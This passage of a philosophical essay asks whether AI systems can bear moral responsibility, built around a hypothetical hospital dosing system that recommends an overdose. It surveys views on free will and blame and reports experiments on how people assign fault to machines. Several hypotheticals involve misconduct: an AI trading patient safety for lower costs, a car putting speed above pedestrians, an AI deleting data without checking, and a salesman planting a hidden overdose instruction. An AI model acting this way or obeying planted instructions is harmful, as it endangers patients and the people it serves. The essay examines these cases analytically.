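Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an account on which responsibility depends only on how an action actually came about. Fischer gives the example of a driver who turns right. The car responds normally, but unknown to him, its steering is broken so that it would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He guides the car to the right, although he could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer calls this "guidance control" and distinguishes it from "regulative control", which also requires the power to steer the car elsewhere. He thinks responsibility requires only guidance control.

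Guidance control has two parts. One is that the process leading to the action responds to reasons. To test this, we keep the kind of process the same, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask what the person would have done given good reasons to act differently. She has to be able to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act on them at least sometimes. The doctor passes if she would have prescribed less for a patient whose notes recorded kidney failure.

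Researchers can run this test on the AI system by changing the notes. If the system recommends 10 milligrams whatever the notes contain, it fails. If the dose changes sensibly with the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, the system responds to medical reasons. To test whether it also responds to moral reasons, the researchers could add that the patient has refused the drug, or that the manufacturer rewards hospitals for prescribing more of it. timfduffy thinks that language models easily meet the requirement, because people can persuade them and stronger arguments persuade them more. But the models in Wu's experiment usually abandoned a correct choice when the experimenter merely pressured them, so they also respond to things that are not reasons. People do this too, and on Fischer's account it does not automatically excuse them.

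Guidance control also requires that the process be the person's own. A hypnotist could implant a way of reasoning that responds well to reasons, but Fischer would not hold the victim responsible for acting on it. He thinks that people make their way of reasoning their own by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world. He calls this "taking responsibility", and thinks people become fitting targets of blame partly by doing it. His sense of the phrase is narrower than owning, explaining and repairing a mistake, but it complicates the first premise of the blame argument, that only an agent that can be blamed can take responsibility.

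He adds that the person must actually have these beliefs about herself, not just say the right words. So the chatbot's sentence "I recommended 10 milligrams" does not show that it owns its way of reasoning unless the sentence expresses something the system believes. Fischer says he could drop this part of the account if his critics forced him to, but he would presumably still need a way to exclude the hypnotist.

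### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a way to find out whether an AI system has beliefs and makes choices. On his definition, anything that meets the following conditions has free will:

- Intentional agency: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
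- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Unlike Fischer, List thinks free will requires real alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church told him to renounce his views. Some philosophers take this as an example of a free choice without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

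List's test for whether something is an intentional agent, adapted from Daniel Dennett, is whether we explain its behaviour best by treating it as one. Dennett thinks being an agent consists in passing this test, while List thinks passing it is evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List does not think a simple chess computer or a thermostat has free will, because we can explain what it does just as well without mentioning choices.

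Like the thermostat, a calculator that multiplies a patient's weight by a fixed number to get a dose is easy to explain without mentioning beliefs or goals. A language model that reads several pages of notes in ordinary English is much harder to explain that way. It may be more informative to say that it took the patient for a healthy adult and was trying to relieve her pain. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that language models had learned internal representations of space and time that held up when the prompt changed. But models sometimes give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, which suggests that they have no stable belief. List agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. Hospital staff could ask the system separately whether 10 milligrams of the drug would be dangerous. If it answered that this would be a tenfold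 overdose, it would be hard to maintain that it recommended 10 milligrams because it believed the dose was right.

The condition about alternatives looks difficult for a computer program to meet, because the exact state of the hardware determines what happens next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose that two slightly different hardware states both count as "the system has read the notes and is looking for a safe dose", but one leads to a dose of 1 milligram and the other to 10. The description in terms of the system's beliefs and goals allows both results, even though each exact state allows only one. List thinks that free will needs alternatives only at this higher level, for people as well as machines.

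This condition is easy to meet. An ordinary description of a roulette wheel also leaves open where the ball will land, even if the exact positions and speeds determine it. The wheel has no free will because saying that it chooses doesn't explain its behaviour any better. So in List's account, free will depends mostly on intentional agency, and whether a system has alternatives depends largely on whether it is an agent.

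For causal control, List requires two statements to be true of the mental state that supposedly caused an action:

1. Without that state, the person would not have acted as they did.
2. With that state, the person would have acted in the same way even if the circumstances had been slightly different.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", and he would have raised it with the same intention in a slightly different meeting. But raising it did not require the exact state his neurons were in. If a few neurons had fired differently, he could still have had the same intention, and he would have raised his arm anyway.

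Whether the AI system had causal control over the wrong dose it recommended depends on how the error arose. Suppose training has left the system with a stable representation of 10 milligrams as the normal dose, so that "10" has by far the highest score. The system would have recommended something else without that representation, but with it would still have recommended 10 milligrams on another ward or from notes in a different order. Because both are true, the system had causal control over the recommendation.

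Now suppose the system represents 1 milligram as the right dose and "1" has the highest score, but the random draw picks "10". The draw made the difference, not any representation of 10 milligrams as the right dose, and a second run would probably give "1". On List's account, the system did not control this output. The case is more like Fischer's example of a driver whose car swerves because he sneezes. If anyone is to blame, it is probably whoever chose the temperature setting or decided nobody needed to check the result.

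*Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that the case for AI responsibility fails on control, because a system can represent complex moral judgments without having relevant control over the things they concern. That is true, but researchers can use List's statements to check whether a system has that control. If they can find the internal state that represents the normal dose, they can alter it and see whether the recommendation changes.

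List does not try to settle whether any current AI system has free will, but the philosopher Frank Martela concludes that two AI agents built on language models have "functional free will". According to *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, a statement from his university, Aalto, he applies the same three conditions to Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary military drone. Voyager is the better evidence, because a philosopher can give an imaginary drone any abilities that would support the conclusion. Martela distinguishes functional free will from a "physical" kind. List would drop the distinction because he holds that free will is a property of agents, not of their physical parts, and the distinction makes the functional kind sound second-rate.

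A dosing system also differs from an agent like Voyager in that it does nothing until someone sends it a patient's notes. List does not think this matters. He compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant much of the time. The dosing system might have free will for the few seconds it works on a case.

An AI system with free will might still not be morally responsible. List thinks that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent also needs moral cognition. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but they largely lack moral cognition. Likewise, a medical system that aimed only to match the textbook dose, without understanding that harm to the patient matters morally, could choose freely without being to blame for the result. List says little about what moral cognition involves, though he does say that free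 will does not require consciousness.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, thinks that free will in the relevant sense demands much more than List's conditions. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute its actions to itself.
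3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives another with someone who causes harm during a seizure. The deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, and others can ask him to justify it. The contrast is persuasive for deliberate wrongs but less so for careless ones. The doctor who guessed at the dose did not commit herself to poisoning anyone. Keshet could say that she committed herself to prescribing without checking, or that she broke the commitment she took on as a doctor.

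In philosophy, intentionality means being *about* something and has no special connection with intending to act. It is intrinsic if a thought is about something for the thinker, as a person's thought about a dog is, and derived if other people supply the meaning, as they do for a thermometer. Keshet connects this distinction to commitment by arguing that someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to and can later recognise whether she did it. A system with only derived intentionality might behave as though it had promised, but it would have no point of view from which to commit itself to anything.

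The fourth premise is the most controversial. Keshet draws on John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough to understand them, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get meaning that does not depend on outside interpreters. Keshet thinks that a model trained on text connects tokens only with other tokens, and that adding images or sound helps only a little, because such models still rely mainly on text. He also denies that selecting a token is a choice, because randomness makes the output less predictable without making the system its author. In his view, writing out intermediate reasoning does not help, because the model produces it in the same way. A system that generates several answers and keeps the most frequent one has not weighed them as competing reasons.

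He is right that a random draw is not a choice. List would agree, since the system has no causal control when the draw overrides its best guess. But a system that samples may still make choices. If the scores depend on what the system takes the patient's condition to be, any choice lies in how it arrives at them. When the correct dose has a probability of 99.9%, the draw almost never changes the result.

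Keshet's claim that training involves no sampling also overlooks reinforcement learning, the technical name for training by reward, in which the model learns from its own samples. In a simple version, the model draws an answer, receives a reward *r*, and the score of each possible answer *i* changes by

η × (*r* − *b*) × (*d*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

where η sets the size of the step, *b* is the average reward, *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*, and *d*ᵢ is 1 for the answer drawn and 0 for the others. Suppose that the right dose earns a reward of 1 and the wrong dose earns 0. At the start, "1" has a probability of 88% and "10" has 12%, so the average reward is 0.88. If the model draws "10" and η is 1, the score for "10" falls by about 0.77 and the score for "1" rises by the same amount. The probability of the wrong dose drops from 12% to about 3%. Real training adjusts the numbers inside the model in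 much smaller steps, but the principle is the same.

Reinforcement learning undermines Keshet's claim that the training objective captures only regularities in how people use language. When the reward depends on whether a proof is valid or a program works, the model is trained to give correct answers. An AI agent that learns by changing files and seeing the results also has some contact with things other than text. But reinforcement learning does not refute the fourth premise. Someone else decides what earns a reward, and an engineer could tune a thermostat by trial and error without giving it thoughts about temperature. Keshet could correct his account of training and still hold that the model's answers mean nothing to the model.

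In an appendix, Keshet replies to four objections. The first comes from Dennett's idea that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well. Keshet replies that useful predictions do not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. This reply applies only partly to List's version, because List treats successful explanation merely as evidence of real agency. But the agency List has in mind does not require meaning *for* the system either.

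The second objection comes from functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what they are made of. Keshet answers that two systems with the same inputs and outputs might differ in whether their states mean anything to them. This reply is weak because functionalists care about how internal states interact, as well as inputs and outputs. A table of stored answers could match a doctor's output without having anything like her internal organisation.

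Keshet replies to compatibilists that he can accept their view, because his account does not require indeterminism. He thinks language models fail even the compatibilist test, since statistical correlations govern what they do and they don't respond to reasons. But a system governed by statistical correlations could still respond to reasons. Electrical and chemical signals govern what the doctor's brain does, and she still does so. To show that language models don't, Keshet would need evidence about how they behave when the reasons change.

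The last objection is that language models can reason well about morality. Keshet replies that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, and that it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. But if a user pasted both answers into one conversation and asked a good model to reconcile them, it would probably do so sensibly. Keshet would presumably call this a simulation of reasoning too. If so, nothing a model could write would count as evidence against him, and his argument depends on the claim about intrinsic intentionality.

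Although Keshet and List reach different conclusions, both say that free will requires control, and neither thinks it requires randomness or unpredictability. They disagree mainly about what makes a state a belief or an intention. For List, it is enough that the state represents the world, guides action and helps to explain what the system does, all of which an outsider can investigate. For Keshet, the state must also mean something to the system itself. He gives no test for this, and an outsider cannot observe it directly even in a person. We assume it in other people because they resemble us. List's account is more useful for examining a hospital's AI system because researchers can apply it, but it may leave out what people have in mind when they say that the doctor *meant* something by her prescription and the machine did not.

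### Whether its makers excuse an AI system

Some philosophers think that an AI system could have every ability a responsible agent needs and still have an excuse, because somebody made it that way. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that having been engineered would undermine a robot's autonomy and therefore its responsibility. Martela points out that developers who instruct an AI system how to behave pass on their own moral convictions to it, but parents also pass theirs on to their children.

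The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses this similarity to argue against compatibilism. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out Pereboom's four cases, in each of which Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons:

- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he decides to kill her.
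- In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not interfere afterwards.
- In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community made Plum reason in this way.
- In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true.

In every case, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually give for free will. The murder fits his character, he wants to act on the desire that moves him, and he can recognise moral reasons and sometimes follows them. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom adds a detail to show that even in Case 1, Plum responds to his circumstances. The neuroscientists raise his selfishness by exactly 15 units, the least that will produce the murder. If Plum had just had a generous pay rise, the murder would have taken 16 units, so with 15 he would have spared her.

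Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. In his view, Plum is excused in every case because factors beyond his control determined his decision. Pereboom thinks this would still be true if a machine that nobody had designed did the neuroscientists' work.

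Some compatibilists respond by accepting that Plum is responsible even in Case 1, and others by looking for a difference between the cases. According to Pereboom, Fischer thinks that Plum is responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, where the reasoning is not Plum's own. Buckareff argues that in Case 1 Plum does not even act intentionally, because the decision passes through someone else's intention. He compares the case to Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and then decides whether to produce the matching movements. The person may move exactly as he intended, but the neurophysiologist is in control.

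A trained AI system most resembles the Plum of Case 2. Developers made it, and they don't intervene when it recommends a dose. If this excuses the AI system, Case 3 would seem to excuse people with a bad upbringing too. Not all the differences between the AI system and Plum help to excuse it. Pereboom's neuroscientists wanted a murderer, whereas the developers of the dosing system wanted correct doses and got a wrong one by accident, so they are more like a medical school that taught a student badly. If Plum is excused because he carried out someone else's plan, the AI system lacks that excuse, since nobody planned the overdose.

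Developers have far more power over a model than parents have over a child. They can train several versions, compare them and discard the ones they dislike. A child also meets other people, and as an adult she can reject much of what her parents taught her. The AI system in the hospital cannot seek out different training. This is probably the best reason for excusing the system but not the doctor, though the difference is one of degree. People often make some allowance for an adult who grew up in a closed and violent community, and a system that kept learning after its release would have less of an excuse.

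timfduffy makes a similar comparison. Genes, environment and chance determine what a person does, while a model's internal numbers, the text in front of it and chance determine what it does. He concludes that language models have about as much free will as people. This moves too fast, because the same could be said of a roulette wheel if its construction took the place of its genes. The comparison shows that having causes does not disqualify a model, but the model would still have to respond to reasons or meet List's conditions.

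Case 1 also has a close counterpart in the hospital. Suppose a salesman gets access to the AI system and adds a hidden instruction to recommend ten times the normal dose of his company's drug. The instruction takes effect just before the system processes the notes, as the neuroscientists' button affects Plum just before he reasons. Fischer and Buckareff could both excuse the system and blame the salesman. They could do the same if he had drugged a doctor's coffee. So some manipulation may excuse an AI system, but it would also excuse a person.

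### If people have no free will either

Pereboom accepts the conclusion of his argument and is a free-will sceptic. He thinks that people lack the free will they would need to *deserve* blame just for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. He admits that a compatibilist can rationally reject the argument by holding that Plum is responsible in Case 1. List replies to sceptics in general that they often ask for too much, such as the power to override the laws of nature or control over everything that shaped one's character. A judge who asks whether someone signed a contract freely is not asking whether they had either kind of control.

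If the sceptics are right, the third premise of the blame argument is true and AI systems have no free will, but neither does the doctor. The second premise then implies that she is not a fitting target of blame, and the first that she cannot take responsibility for the overdose. Yet she can still admit that she prescribed 10 milligrams, tell the family why and help to treat the patient. A sceptic must either count this as taking responsibility and reject the first premise, or say that nobody ever takes responsibility. Either way, free will is not a difference between people and machines.

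Free will sceptics can still tell people what they ought to do. Pereboom gives the example of a husband who cannot currently control his abusive behaviour. It would be unfair to demand that he should already have stopped if he was unable to. But it can make sense to tell him that he ought not to behave this way in future, if he may become able to stop and hearing this may help. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system. Telling it that it ought to check every dose against a reference table makes sense if this changes what it does, whether or not it deserved blame for its last mistake.

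A sceptic about free will who still wants to treat the doctor differently from the machine needs some other difference between them. The doctor can feel guilty about the overdose, and her colleagues and the patient's family will be angry with her in a way that few people are angry with software. P. F. Strawson thought that such responses are more basic than any theory of free will and don't need one to justify them.

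## Whether responsibility depends on how people blame and praise

In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson points out how much people mind about one another's attitudes towards them. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they were trying to help you or acting out of contempt, but you will resent it far more in the second case. Strawson uses the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as gratitude for goodwill and resentment of ill will or indifference. People also have them on behalf of others, as when a nurse is indignant about how a doctor treated a patient, and towards themselves, as when the doctor feels guilty.

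Some pleas make resentment fade. "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" excuses someone for a particular injury. We still regard him as a responsible person but accept that he bore us no ill will. The doctor would have such an excuse for the overdose if the manufacturer had misprinted the dosing table. "He's only a child", by contrast, exempts someone from resentment more generally, because it presents him as unable yet to take a full part in adult relationships.

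We tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards people who are exempt, seeing them as people "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We may fear, pity or even love them, but we do not resent or forgive them. We can talk and negotiate with them, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them. We can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, out of curiosity or to rest from the strain of involvement. A hospital manager might do this when working out why tired doctors misread dosing tables.

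Strawson thinks determinism would give us no reason to take the objective attitude towards everybody. Determinism does not imply that everyone who causes an injury does so by accident or in ignorance, so it provides no universal excuse. It provides no universal exemption either, because we exempt people for being abnormal or immature, and not everyone can be abnormal. He also thinks people could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether, since they would have to give up personal relationships as we know them. If we could choose, we should ask whether human life would be better or worse without these attitudes, and the truth of determinism would not affect the answer.

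Strawson concludes that the whole framework of attitudes "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares it to the habit of drawing conclusions about the future from past experience, which people can refine but did not choose and could not abandon.

Philosophers disagree about how Strawson's argument works. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about his lecture, describes two common readings. On one, people cannot give up the reactive attitudes. On the other, nobody can challenge a whole practice using ideas that only make sense within it. Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction, which, according to the book, neither reading would lead us to expect. The first reading is of little use to anyone who wants to blame machines, because even if people cannot stop resenting one another, they can easily go on treating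 software as software.

### If attribution is what counts

People who say that only humans can take responsibility often appeal to the free will that humans are credited with. If Strawson is right, they do not have to prove that anyone has free will in some deeper sense. But if people are responsible because others treat them as responsible, the claim that only humans can take responsibility describes only a custom, which could change. People could start treating AI systems the same way, and the systems would then become responsible too.

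People sometimes blame things that are not to blame. A driver may swear at a car that will not start, but he would not seriously consider whether to forgive it. On Strawson's account, this is because resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, and the car has no attitude towards the driver. Strawson thinks that the general framework of attitudes such as resentment needs no justification, but he leaves "endless room" for criticism within it. Whether to resent a machine is a question within the framework, so someone who resents one needs a reason to think it has shown ill will or indifference.

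Some AI systems may give people a reason to blame them. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. This looks much more like indifference than a car failing to start because of a flat battery. In other work, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that an AI system's actions can show its "quality of will", and that the system can be blameworthy for them. If so, the self-driving car could deserve anger in a way that the car with the flat battery could not.

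The hospital's AI system would resemble an indifferent doctor if it traded patients' safety for lower costs, but a badly taught one if it had learned the wrong dose. On List's account of agency, the system in the first case could actually be indifferent, whereas Keshet would say that it can't be callous towards a patient at all.

Strawson also discusses young children, whom parents treat partly as responsible and partly as creatures to train. Parents scold a toddler who cannot yet fully understand blame, and over the years the child becomes responsible: "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." Scolding helps because the child is already developing the ability to resent others, make demands of them and feel guilty. An AI system that learns from criticism might learn only to produce fewer of the outputs that people criticise, without becoming responsible.

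### Reasons to blame a machine that is not to blame

Blaming a machine could be useful even if the machine did not deserve it. Altehenger and Menges point out that blame has several uses besides making the guilty suffer, which they do not consider valuable. It can change the offender's behaviour, start a conversation about what went wrong, and lead people to rely on the offender less. A pedestrian who rages at a self-driving car also protests that her safety matters and shows bystanders which rules she cares about. The car need not understand her for blame to have these effects. They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh it. The usual objection to blaming the innocent is that it hurts them unfairly, but blame does not seem to hurt an AI system.

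Altehenger and Menges note that people still condemn American slaveholders who died long ago, which they take to show that blame need not reach its target. But the slaveholders were responsible people when they did wrong. The example shows that blame can have a point when the offender cannot hear it, not that it can have a point when there was never a responsible offender. The pedestrian could also protest just as loudly against the company that set the car's priorities. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming the machine may let its designer off too easily, but they reply that sometimes no human is to blame, and that sometimes a bystander needs to show solidarity with a victim on the spot, when only the machine is there.

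Goetze is less sympathetic. He writes that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void" (quoted in Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025, *Till I can get my satisfaction*). Altehenger and Menges would presumably answer that other people can still hear the blame.

Those other people may learn something from it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, hold that AI systems cannot be responsible, but that complaints about them help to locate what went wrong. They discuss a lawsuit in which families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park divide complaints about AI systems into three types, which one can imagine hearing from nurses after the overdose:

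- "I don't know where it got that dose" is a complaint of ignorance, and suggests that the system needs to be easier to understand.
- "It wouldn't let me change the dose" is a complaint of diminished control, and suggests that the hospital has given the system too much authority.
- "It should never recommend something that dangerous" is condemnation, and suggests that the system has crossed a line that people consider basic.

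This is a sensible way to begin an investigation, but the article is an opinion piece and does not test how often such complaints lead to the right cause. A nurse might say the system overruled her when in fact she never checked the dose.

### Wanting to punish what cannot be punished

Psychologists have measured how far people react to machines as they do to one another. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 US residents about a harm in medicine or war. Each participant read that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused it, either alone or under supervision. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.4 for machines and 2.4 for humans. Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they considered the machines barely aware of their actions, giving them an average awareness rating of 0.5.

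On average, participants doubted that punishment would deter a machine or serve as retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay compensation. Their wish to punish machines was probably not just a wish to retrain them. Participants did think that a machine could learn from its mistakes, but those with more faith in its ability to reform were no keener to punish it (the correlation was −0.02). Those who expected punishment to deter the machine or to achieve retribution were somewhat keener, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28.

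Ungless and colleagues describe an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own money so that the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. If people can want to punish something while knowing that the punishment is pointless, their desire to punish it is weak evidence that it deserves punishment.

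Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law deals with a case correctly but the victims feel that nobody has answered for it. They cite Mulligan's argument that people cannot choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. A patient who is angry with the hospital's AI system may get little comfort from a fine on its developer, even if the developer is at fault.

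### Where the blame goes when the machine cannot bear it

A court cannot find an AI system at fault, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, investigated what jurors do with the blame they would otherwise give it. They registered their questions and analysis in advance and recruited 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four cases:

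- A criminal clones a woman's voice from her online videos to fake her kidnapping, and her husband does not check before paying.
- A man follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from a chatbot, ignores its advice to see a doctor, and is harmed because he already had kidney problems.
- An editor gives an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which later reproduces it.
- An AI system deletes business data from a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

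Participants in the experiment first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and participants divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, with a calculator showing the result as they typed. Learning this rarely led them to change their verdicts in a way that crossed a legal threshold.

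In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. Participants gave it some fault in about 40% of judgements about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

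When participants could no longer blame the system, they often moved its share to the victim or the user. The researchers estimate that this happened in somewhere between 27% and 73% of the judgements in which the system had received some fault. The range is wide because it depends on what one thinks *should* have happened to the system's share, as three participants' judgements of the manuscript case illustrate. All three began with the same percentages but finished differently:

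| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave all of the system's share to the company. Participant B increased the other three shares proportionally, so the company still had somewhat more fault than the user and four times as much as the victim. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

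If the company ought to take over the system's whole share, as an employer does for an employee, both B and C shifted blame onto the victim and the user. By this standard, 71 of 97 judgements (73%) shifted blame. If scaling up everyone's share is acceptable, only C shifted blame, and the figure is 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure better measures whether people changed their minds about who is at fault, because someone who scales up the shares still compares the victim, company and user in the same way. The higher figure is more relevant to a victim, who would lose money either way.

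Even the lower figure may be partly noise. People often give slightly different answers when asked again, and the researchers had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new in between. The judgements are also partly legal, because participants first learned tests that American courts use for negligence, such as whether a careful party would have acted differently. Some may have given the system a share of the fault because it failed such a test, without resenting the system.

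Believing that AI systems have minds does not seem to explain much of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to rate how capable the AI systems they used every day were of planning and controlling themselves, and of feeling pain and pleasure. People who gave higher ratings assigned only slightly more fault to the AI system in the cases, and the relationship could have been due to chance.

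### Sharing responsibility with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people held themselves more responsible when something went wrong if they worked with an AI system than if they worked with another person. The paper reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined that they approved loans at a bank together with either an AI system or a human colleague. They read that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, but not which member had made the mistake. They then rated their own share of the responsibility on a slider from 0, meaning none of it was theirs, to 100. Participants paired with an AI system gave themselves an average of 48, compared with 41 for those paired with a human colleague.

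The difference was larger in the other three experiments, between 9 and 14 points. It appeared whether participants judged themselves or another employee, and whether the team had falsified customers' finances or just given files the wrong numbers. Relative to how much individual answers varied, the effects ranged from small to fairly large (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). Participants still assigned some of the responsibility to the AI system. In the second experiment, they gave the human employee about 65 points and the system the other 35.

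Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI system as less autonomous, or less able to act independently, than a human colleague. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference between the two kinds of team. Neither how much of a mind participants attributed to their partner nor a feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that fitted the answer they had just given. The researchers also did not register the experiments in advance, and every scenario was about an imaginary bank.

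They think that participants had no reason to favour either member of the team and should have divided responsibility equally on average. This is doubtful, because most people know that companies expect employees to check what an AI system produces, and participants may reasonably have inferred that the employee had failed to check. If so, the result reflects ordinary beliefs about people's roles at work rather than a bias.

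Results are mixed on whether people blame humans more than machines. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes in the same car, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more. The results seem to depend largely on which comparison researchers ask people to make.

### What people's reactions can establish

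These experiments study how people hold others responsible, and people can do this wrongly. Ungless and colleagues mention that medieval courts put animals on trial. A survey showing that most villagers approved would help explain the trials, but would not show that the animals deserved them. Similarly, if the share of mock jurors who blame AI systems rose from 36% to 90%, that alone would not make the hospital's system more to blame for the overdose.

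Surveys can correct mistaken claims about what people think. They show, for example, that people do not reserve all blame for humans. Nor do people confidently deny free will to machines. In a study by Nahmias and colleagues, cited by Ungless and colleagues, participants were "not very confident" in their beliefs about whether robots have it. A case against AI responsibility based on what humans are credited with therefore relies on divided and unsettled opinions.

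Surveys can also help show which standards people apply when they blame. If people assign less responsibility to an AI system because they think it is less autonomous, they apparently care about control, as Fischer and List do. This gives some support to theories of responsibility that require control, because those theories are supposed to describe the concept people use. But researchers have to examine a particular AI system to find out whether it has control.

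Researchers could learn more by testing whether people excuse machines as they excuse one another. They could tell participants that the wrong dose came from an unlucky random draw, that a salesman had tampered with the system, or that the system had put the hospital's costs above the patient's life. Someone who blamed the system only in the last case would be responding to the apparent quality of its will, whereas someone who blamed it equally in all three would be closer to a person kicking a car that won't start. Even the first participant could be wrong about the machine, however, if nothing in it could amount to indifference.

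Strawson thinks that what someone is able to feel matters too. If a person is "wholly impervious" to guilt and similar feelings about his own conduct, Strawson thinks we tend to see him as a problem to manage and no longer as a member of the moral community. An AI system that could not feel guilt would seem to be in the same position, however many jurors were angry with it.

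## Shame and guilt

People who think that a machine cannot take responsibility often mean that it would not feel bad about its mistakes. The blame argument makes this a requirement, since its second premise says that only an agent that can feel guilt or shame is a fitting target of blame. The doctor who caused the overdose could feel bad about it in several ways:

- Guilt is about what she did. She thinks "I should have looked up the dose" and wants to make it up to the patient.
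- Shame is about what she is. She thinks "I'm a careless doctor" and wants to keep out of her colleagues' sight.
- Regret is about a decision. She sees that guessing was a mistake and resolves to check the table from now on.
- Remorse is about the person she hurt. She keeps imagining what the patient went through.

The usual distinction between guilt and shame owes most to the psychologist June Tangney. According to *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, Tangney and Dearing think that shame does more harm because people find it much harder to change who they are than what they do. Someone who feels guilty can apologise or compensate the victim, but someone who feels ashamed has no such remedy and tends to avoid people or lash out at them. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* adds that shame is usually more painful than guilt,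 and that it also drives people to deny what happened.

Shame and guilt are hard to separate in practice. *The Moralizing Effect* notes that people often feel both at once and use the words inconsistently. *When style meets strategy* describes newer work in which the effects of each depend on the circumstances. For example, a doctor who thinks "I'm careless" may hide in her office or sign up for a course on prescribing.

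Shame may be part of having a conscience. In a study of prisoners, Tangney and Stuewig claimed that only psychopaths have no capacity for shame, and concluded that in such extreme groups some shame is better than no self-critical emotion. *Intersubjectivity and interaction* questions limiting this conclusion to extreme groups. If a complete lack of shame is a mark of people who do not care about others, some shame is probably a normal part of caring.

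The philosopher David Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, distinguishes guilt, which makes a person try to repair a relationship, from remorse, which makes her go over the damage again and again from the victim's point of view. He doesn't mind if others count remorse as part of guilt, as long as they agree that people want it from those who have wronged them.

### What guilt might do

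Guilt could matter to responsibility because it lets a wrongdoer feel the force of blame. Michael McKenna, whose view Shoemaker builds on, compares blame to a conversation. When the patient's daughter shouts at the doctor, she wants the doctor to grasp what the doctor has done to the family. McKenna thinks only someone who can resent others can understand this demand and respond to it. If he is right, something with no such emotions can't understand blame or respond to it.

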